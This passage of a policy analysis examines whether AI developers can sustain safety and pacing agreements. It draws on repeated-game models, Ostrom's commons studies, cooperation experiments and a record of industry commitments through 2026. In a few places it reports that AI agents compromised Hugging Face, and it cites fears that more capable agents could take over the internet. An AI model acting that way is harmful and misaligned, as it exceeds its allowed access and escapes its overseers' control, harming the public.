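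In this example, however, safety spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 62%, because a lone racer still beats a safe developer that it doesn't help. Rewards also attract free riders, since a safe developer can accept help and give none, moving at speed 2 while its helper moves at 0.7. Developers would have to help only those that help them in return, as in a club that can exclude people. If the shared knowledge speeds up work on capabilities as well as safety, sharing it may also bring dangerous systems closer.

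### How do communities punish without a state?

Many communities have solved these problems for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for 100 to 1,000 years. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out the conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common and the failed ones mostly lacked.

In these communities, people often benefited personally from catching or punishing rule-breakers. The Swiss village of Törbel barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Where farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line waited nearby for their turn and saw at once if the previous one ran over time.

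Penalties were also graduated. A first offence usually brought a small fine, and only repeated or serious offences brought heavy fines or exclusion. Ostrom argued that most members were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did. A small fine reassured them that someone was checking, without driving out anyone who had made a mistake or had a bad year. Cartels that compensated members for others' overselling, instead of starting a price war, did something similar.

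AI developers meet some of Ostrom's conditions:

| Condition | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who can use the resource | Partly. Few companies are at the frontier, but others are months behind |
| Rules that suit the resource | Doubtful, because there is no settled way to measure dangerous capabilities |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes. The companies draft their own |
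| Monitors are users or answer to them | Partly. Some companies admit outside evaluators |
| Graduated penalties | No agreed scale of penalties |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No agreed procedure |
| The state lets users organise | Partly. The White House favours voluntary standards, but competition law may limit them |

An eighth condition, that large systems should be built up from smaller self-governing ones, matters less for a handful of companies.

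The developers could agree on penalties and procedures fairly quickly, but they would still differ from the communities Ostrom studied. Those communities had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended on the resource and expected their children to depend on it too. A farmer who stole water for a night gained only that night's water, while a developer that trained a model in secret might win the race. A small first fine is reasonable for a company that skips a test, but it would not deter a secret training run.

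### A standards authority without a law behind it

An outside body can punish without hurting itself, if it has the power. The penalty must be large when the prize is large. In the earlier example, cheating has a 10% chance of winning 50 a year permanently, so no amount of patience sustains the agreement. To deter a developer with a δ of 0.9, the body would have to fine it about 43, more than four years of a careful developer's income, whenever it cheated and failed to win. This assumes that both developers then return to being careful.

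In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an outside, US-led body that would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

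Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that participation would be voluntary at first but would later be required to deploy a model in the United States.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order had failed to win enough support within the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that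 they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. In late September, its founders were considering candidates for chief executive but had not set out what enforcement powers it would have.

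FINRA's harshest penalty is expulsion. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to leave the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The Standards Authority has no comparable legal backing, so a developer it expelled could go on training and selling models as before.

Expulsion could even leave a developer better off. In the public-goods game with six developers and a total return of 2, a developer that leaves while the other five keep contributing gets 2.67 instead of 2. Expulsion would therefore hurt only if membership brought private benefits worth more than 0.67, such as access to shared research or to customers that require certified models.

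The brokers' history shows how such benefits might work. When Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938, brokers were free to stay out, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. Even while membership was voluntary, though, the law gave the association its powers and the SEC supervised it.

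The companies outside the Standards Authority also limit what it can do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But on 29 September, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the three founders in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord brought in more companies than the Standards Authority had, but it left them to punish one another, which can hurt the company that does the punishing and lets each company leave the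 job to others.

Even a body with real powers may hesitate to use them against the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber the industry's representatives, though critics still worry about whose interests those members come to serve. The article recommends paying for the writing of AI safety standards only with money from outside the industry. It also recommends guaranteeing evaluators access to models, since a company that can withdraw access can escape an unwelcome finding.

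A proposal from June 2026 would instead rely on a matchmaker, an intermediary between developers that charges fees. The fees would give it a reason to do work that each developer prefers to leave to the others. But a matchmaker without legal powers can take from a cheat only what the cheat has already handed over. If each developer left a deposit of more than 2.6, about a quarter of a careful year's income, that would deter a single year's cheating at p = 0.1. A developer could still go to court to dispute the loss of its deposit.

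### Can staff, customers and insurers do the punishing?

Some outsiders have their own reasons to punish a developer, so the punishment does not depend on an agreement or a volunteer. At p = 0.1, a lone racer would gain nothing from cheating if it lost a little over a fifth of its income because customers disliked its conduct. Rivals would gladly serve those customers. Forgiveness is also less of a problem, because the developers cannot agree among themselves to call off the punishment. But many customers want the most capable model, and few can tell whether a developer has kept its word.

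Employees know more than rivals do and may see a breach months earlier. A few researchers who are hard to replace could also delay a project by leaving. Two workers had resigned from major developers over the industry's risks by mid-September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but two resignations do little harm to a large company. Internal warnings can also fail. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents compromised Hugging Face. Staff pressure is strongest when departing employees can say publicly what they saw and have somewhere safer to go.

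An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a direct incentive to charge careless developers more, and it can demand an inspection before it offers cover. Its influence depends on how much developers expect to owe. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned of significant and unpredictable legal claims. Such claims make insurance more valuable, but courts punish harm, not the breaking of a promise to rivals, so a developer that secretly broke a pacing agreement without causing an accident might owe nothing. In the largest disasters, neither the insurer nor the developer could pay out more than it has.

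## What do people do when they play these games for money?

Game theorists can work out when restraint would last among players who calculate correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Economists pay real people to play the same games to see what they do. An experimenter can set the discount factor, the payoffs and what each player sees, none of which anyone has measured for an AI company.

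### Why isn't patience enough?

A laboratory game can't go on forever, so experimenters decide at random after each round whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is 75%, δ is 0.75. When a game ends, the players start a new one, usually with a different partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, most of them with random endings. In all, 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ.

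An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, included a set of payoffs that closely resembles the careful-or-fast game at p = 0.1. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.40. Fifty people played at δ = 0.5 and 38 at δ = 0.75, so cooperation could be an equilibrium for both groups. Estimates from their choices suggest that 76% of players always defected when δ was 0.5, but only 11% did when it was 0.75.

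The likely reason is doubt about the other player. The grim-trigger threshold assumes that each player is sure the other will begin by cooperating. Suppose instead that a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or to race every year. Let S be its payoff from being careful while the rival races. Being careful at first then pays only if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

At p = 0.1, S is 3.6, and the threshold rises from 0.425 to 5.48/9, or about 0.61. The stricter threshold for the laboratory game is also about 0.61, which is between the two values of δ the players faced.

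As δ rises, a developer needs much less confidence that its rival is playing grim trigger before it should start by being careful. In the careful-or-fast game, it must think the chance is at least 76% when δ is 0.5, 27% when δ is 0.75, and 9% when δ is 0.9.

The pooled data show the same pattern. The figures below are the percentages of players who cooperated in the opening round of a game:

| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
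|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation also pays at even odds that the partner always defects | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Even passing the stricter test does not guarantee much cooperation. In two versions of the game with a δ of 0.875, players needed to be only 5% confident in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile in the first, and 35% confident in the second. By the seventh game, 86% of players cooperated in the opening round of the first version and about a third did in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is high only when it is worthwhile even for players who have a lot of doubt about their partner. The grim-trigger threshold is therefore a minimum, and an agreement between developers that only just meet it will probably fail.

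The players' behaviour also supports the idea that threats sustain agreements. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of their behaviour, and very few cooperated unconditionally. Known endings had roughly the effect theory predicts. Cooperation typically collapsed towards the end of games with a fixed number of rounds. In a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó, players cooperated less in such games than in games of the same expected length with a random ending. In a public-goods experiment, however, contributions were no higher overall with a random ending.

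Players responded much more strongly to the chance of another round once they had practised. For one set of payoffs, the pooled data imply that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% lifts cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. AI developers will not get to play their race fifteen times. Their executives may have learned from other dealings with rivals, but the small effect in the first game is a reason to doubt that companies will respond to long-run incentives as strongly as practised players do.

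### Will people pay to punish a free rider?

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the linear public-goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group each round.

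The students also played ten rounds in which they could punish one another after seeing what each member had contributed. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Since everyone knew when the game would end, players who cared only about money would neither contribute nor punish, but the students did both:

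| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment possible | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell, and in the last round 53% of students in fixed groups and 75% of those in changing groups gave nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces this kind of decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do but prefer to give a little less than them. If everyone gives 80% of what the group gave on average in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens falls to about 3 after five rounds, even though nobody set out to give nothing. If AI companies each try to be slightly less cautious than the industry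 average, their caution could decline in the same way.

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, so many students seem to have expected free riders to be punished. Students punished free riders even when they knew they would never meet them again and so could not benefit from their later contributions. This eases the problem of second-order free riders, who leave others to pay for punishment. Fehr and Gächter think anger drives the punishment. When they described to 33 other people a free rider in a group of generous contributors, the median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

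But in the opening round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less than groups that could not. Punishment began to raise earnings in the fourth round for groups with fixed members and in the ninth for groups whose members changed. By the last round, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing ones. Each penalty fell on one person, so the results support penalties aimed at a company that breaks an agreement. They do not show that companies could safely discipline one another by returning to a race.

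Later research found that people also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A punisher could pay one token to take three from someone else. The possibility of punishment raised contributions in 11 cities but made no significant difference in the other five. These four cities show how widely the results varied:

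| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In some cities, students punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as they punished free riders. Revenge is a likely motive, because students who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish such contributors in the next round. Students contributed less in cities where this kind of punishment was more common. It was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and benefit fraud, but a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot establish the cause.

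The students could not see who had punished them, but an AI company would often know and could retaliate. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment may work better where formal law enforcement also works well. If so, companies could not simply replace a regulator with informal penalties.

### Does a shared disaster make people cooperate?

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues used a game to test whether the threat of a shared loss would make people contribute enough to prevent it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the game and repeats part of the experiment. Six players each start with €40 and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending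 on the version.

An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20 if the group succeeds. Suppose five players have paid their share and the sixth pays nothing. The group misses the target, so the sixth player's €40 is worth an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying is therefore the best reply at 90% but not at 10%, and at 50% the average payoff is the same either way.

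Most of Milinski's groups missed the target, and even when the risk of loss was 90%, only about half reached it. As in a stag hunt, players could have reached the better equilibrium but could not count on one another to choose it. They also had to work out who would make up any shortfall. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group fell behind, but it did not change how genuine free riders behaved.

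Players in Milinski's game knew how much they needed to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared groups that knew the amount needed to prevent a disaster with groups that did not. The 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and in the basic version everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

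In another version, a spinning wheel set the danger point somewhere between 100 and 200 chips after the students had contributed:

| Group average, in chips | Danger point known to be 150 | Danger point between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Total pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Total contributed | 151 | 77 |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that did not know the danger point promised more than the groups that did, but contributed about half as much. Anyone judging by the pledges would have expected the wrong groups to succeed. Only two groups that knew the danger point failed, each because one student contributed far less than promised.

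The payoffs explain the difference. When students know that 150 chips are enough and nine of them have contributed 15 each, the tenth can complete the total for €6, which prevents a loss of €15 and earns the student €0.75 from the chips themselves. When the danger point is unknown, each chip beyond the first 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. The chip also pays that student €0.05. Because a €1 chip returns only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the whole group, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

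Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not have this effect. When players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups that knew the danger point avoided disaster, and all ten that didn't know it failed to do so. Both results support the theory of tipping points, in which fear of a disaster sustains cooperation only if the players know roughly where it begins.

With these payoffs, the students could tolerate only a little uncertainty about the danger point. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an extra chip in that range is worth 0.05 + 15/*w* euros to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, the width of a range from 142 to 158. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the predicted sharp dividing line in a further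 experiment and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

AI developers do not know where their danger point is either, and they have no agreed scale for giving even a range. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that general agreement about the danger will lead them to hold back enough.

However, the students stood to lose only €15. If they had stood to lose more than €95, buying an extra chip would have been worthwhile even with a range of 100 chips. Developers who fear extinction could have reason to hold back even without knowing where the danger begins. For those who count only their own commercial losses, research that locates the danger point would probably do more for cooperation than better estimates of a disaster's severity. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* considers warning signs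 of an approaching threshold as a possible remedy. Safety tests might provide such signs for AI if developers agreed in advance which results should make them slow down.

### What happens in an AI race for money?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people through the online platform Prolific to play a version of the race model in which developers compete for both market income and a final prize. They put the participants in pairs and asked each to act as a company developing a technology.

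In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe player moved one step and paid a safety cost of 1, while an unsafe player moved 1.5 steps and paid nothing. They divided a prize of 4 in proportion to their steps, which gave these payoffs for the round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From round five onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

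If each player sticks to one choice throughout a nine-round race, the expected payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, and safety should be much easier to choose at 90%. For safety to be the better choice, a player needs to be 68% sure that the rival will be safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% sure when it is 90%.

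Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand, also didn't predict who would be unsafe.

The rules may help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. A player can be safe for eight rounds and unsafe for one. Against a rival who is always safe, the longer step in that unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. A severe penalty for constant racing therefore does little to deter a single well-timed breach, unless the rival has time to respond.

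Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. When a player was level with their rival and had just made a safe choice, the odds that they would choose unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make unsafe choices later.

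Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which predicts that weaker teams take more risks. The rules also gave players who were behind good reason to gamble, because a loser could not suffer a setback, so an unsafe choice carried a risk only if it helped the player catch up.

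The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices. Being ahead was also not linked to the same drop in risk-taking among players who had just made an unsafe choice. Because each choice depends on everything that came before it, these associations do not prove that falling behind causes people to take risks. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one.

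In this race, an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the harm that risk-taking can do to rivals and the public. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, which made it easy to respond to a breach but also let unsafe behaviour spread quickly from one player to the other.

### Would companies behave like the participants?

Most participants in these experiments were students, and they played for small sums. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned about $34 each for a two-hour session, including a fee for turning up. A company's directors may have billions of dollars at stake, months to decide and lawyers to advise them. They also answer to investors, who can replace an executive for giving up profits to protect the public.

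These differences affect some results more than others. Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperated when it paid and mostly failed to when it did not, so there is little reason to expect profit-seeking companies to do better with the same incentives. The willingness to punish free riders at a loss is less likely to carry over to companies, because an executive may have to justify the cost to a board.

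The laboratory also makes cooperation easier in several ways. Participants know the payoffs, can usually see what others have done, and cannot secretly prepare for the next round. Companies have other advantages that most laboratory players lacked, such as years of contact with one another and the chance to write detailed agreements. The cartels that lasted for decades had these advantages too.

The experiments are therefore better at showing which changes help or harm cooperation than at predicting how often it will succeed. When groups knew the danger point, 18 of 20 avoided disaster, but this does not mean AI developers would have a 90% chance of doing so. Averages are a poor guide when only a few companies are at the frontier, because a single unusual one can decide the outcome, as one student did in each of the two groups that failed. People who choose to lead an AI company may also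 be more competitive or more optimistic about the risks than the average participant.

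## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, which gives us a record to compare with the laboratory results. A company breaks a promise if it does something the terms rule out or misses a date it agreed to. It revises a promise if it openly changes the terms first. Some promises are so loosely worded that no conduct would clearly break them.

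These differences matter when the only penalty is the response of other developers. They can respond to a clear breach, but when a company revises its promise, they have to decide whether it has defected or has only been honest about what it will do. If the promise was vague, they can't tell whether the company has broken it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and report publicly on what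 their models could and could not do. They did not promise to limit the speed of development.

The original terms applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose next model fell just short of that level had no obligations under them. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the terms to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

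The terms included no monitoring or penalties. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The first thorough check came two years later, when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator.

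| | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

A low score means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, and others hardly developed models of their own. But a rival could not have distinguished these companies from ones that neglected security.

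It is also hard to tell whether the commitments caused the high scores. The six best performers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and companies that signed early tended to do better than those that signed late. The commitments may have led these companies to do more, or they may have signed early because they were already doing most of what the White House asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed as a result of a commitment, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

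The study appeared 25 months after the first companies signed. In the careful-or-fast game with p = 0.1, an agreement between developers with a yearly discount factor of 0.63 lasts only if they notice cheating within about 22 months. A study that took 25 months would be too late to sustain such an agreement, even if its evidence were conclusive.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

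Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework in time. METR, the evaluation organisation, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. By that count, eight of the 20 signatories had broken a clear promise. The terms included no penalty, and most of the companies at the frontier were among the 12, so other companies had little reason to respond to the breaches.

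The promise to stop is much harder to test, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI, for example, pledged that if a model reached the "critical" tier of its safety policy, the company would pause development until it could build better controls. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought the July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face might have crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

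By December, OpenAI had rated two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as critical for their hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, said its own tests supported the rating. OpenAI's pledge allows work to continue once the controls are good enough, so continuing did not necessarily break it. But OpenAI also decides whether the controls are good enough, so its rivals could know that a model had reached the threshold and still be unable to tell whether OpenAI had kept its pledge.

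### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a rival does not match them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

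Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar provision. The company reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. The same assumption makes Conitzer's example of the neighbours and their candles a stag hunt.

Such a clause is a conditional strategy similar to tit-for-tat. It can support an agreement because a rival that cuts its safeguards can expect to lose any advantage it gains before long. It also keeps a careful company from bearing the burden of safeguards alone, which makes the company more willing to promise them.

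The same clause can unwind an agreement. Suppose six developers all maintain strong safeguards. One does so unconditionally, and the others do so only as long as at least one, two, three, four and five other developers do the same. What happens after a lapse depends on who lapses:

| Developer that drops its safeguards | Developers that follow | Developers still careful |
|---|---|---|
| The one that requires five others | None | 5 |
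| The one that requires three others | Those that require five and four | 3 |
| The unconditional one | All the rest, one after another | 0 |

The whole arrangement depends on the unconditional developer's promise, even though that developer seems to gain least from it. If it drops its safeguards, each of the other five has only four careful partners left. The one that requires five then drops its safeguards too, which leaves too few partners for the next, and so on.

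A single careless rival can trigger OpenAI's clause, even if that rival is not party to any agreement. This makes the clause as easy to trigger as the promise that depends on five other developers. As with accidental lapses, the chance that at least one competitor will trigger it in a given year rises with the number of competitors.

Misjudging a rival's safeguards adds to the problem. Suppose two companies match each other's safeguards, but each believes the other's are 10% weaker than they really are. After five rounds of adjustment, both companies' safeguards have fallen to 59% of their original level, though neither company meant to undercut the other. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above its rival's would prevent this if OpenAI could measure the rival's safeguards accurately, but companies keep much of their security secret.

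Evidence of danger would be a safer trigger. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails. The other developers would be notified and would also pause related work until they had adequate precautions. Unlike a matching clause, which lets developers be less careful when a rival is careless, this scheme would make them more careful when a rival's model fails a test. A company would also lose less by reporting a failed test, since its rivals would have to pause too. But the rivals might be tempted to carry on, and a company that expected this would have reason to hide the result.

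### From pausing alone to pausing together

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Quartz, Anthropic presented the decision as a response to a regulatory climate in which national competitiveness had come to matter more than precaution.

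Anthropic revised this promise rather than breaking it, since it changed the policy openly, but that did not reassure its critics. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

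If only the most capable model creates the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses while a rival moves ahead gives up income and achieves little. But a promise to pause is useful to others only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. A company that withdraws its promise when competition intensifies gives rivals a reason to doubt its next one. It also resembles the developer in the six-developer example that holds back unconditionally, and whose departure removes the support for everyone else's restraint.

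In June, Anthropic set out what it would want from a slowdown in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. To be credible, a slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Quartz noted that Anthropic had raised $65 billion the month before and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

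These conditions closely match what repeated-game models require. But Anthropic's only firm promise in the post was to organise discussions with governments, researchers and other companies and publish the results. It did not promise to slow down by any date.

The July statement by employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked even less of the companies. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than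 to pause now.

The statement therefore contained no promise that a company could break. It did show each developer that senior people at its rivals shared its worries, which could help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

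- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer admits a team of them.
- **Coordination among democracies:** developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Others can test this promise, and Anthropic has since let METR in. The second step, which would actually slow development, depends on other companies, and the third depends on governments.

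ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would reduce a country's strategic advantage only a little and could make everyone much safer.

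By Amodei's own reasoning, the second step without the third would probably gain less time than he hoped for. He thought that an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by Berkowitz, that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. If the followers keep to their normal pace, the leaders gain exactly as much extra time as they have lead, however sharply they slow down. For example, if leaders with a 93-day lead slow to half pace, the followers catch up after 186 days, and in that time the leaders make progress that would normally have taken them 93. Estimates of the lead over open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, range from about three months now to a possible nine months later.

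Three rivals replied on the day the essay came out, but their commitments differed. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing specific. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators and would not go public that year. He also said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to act on safety.

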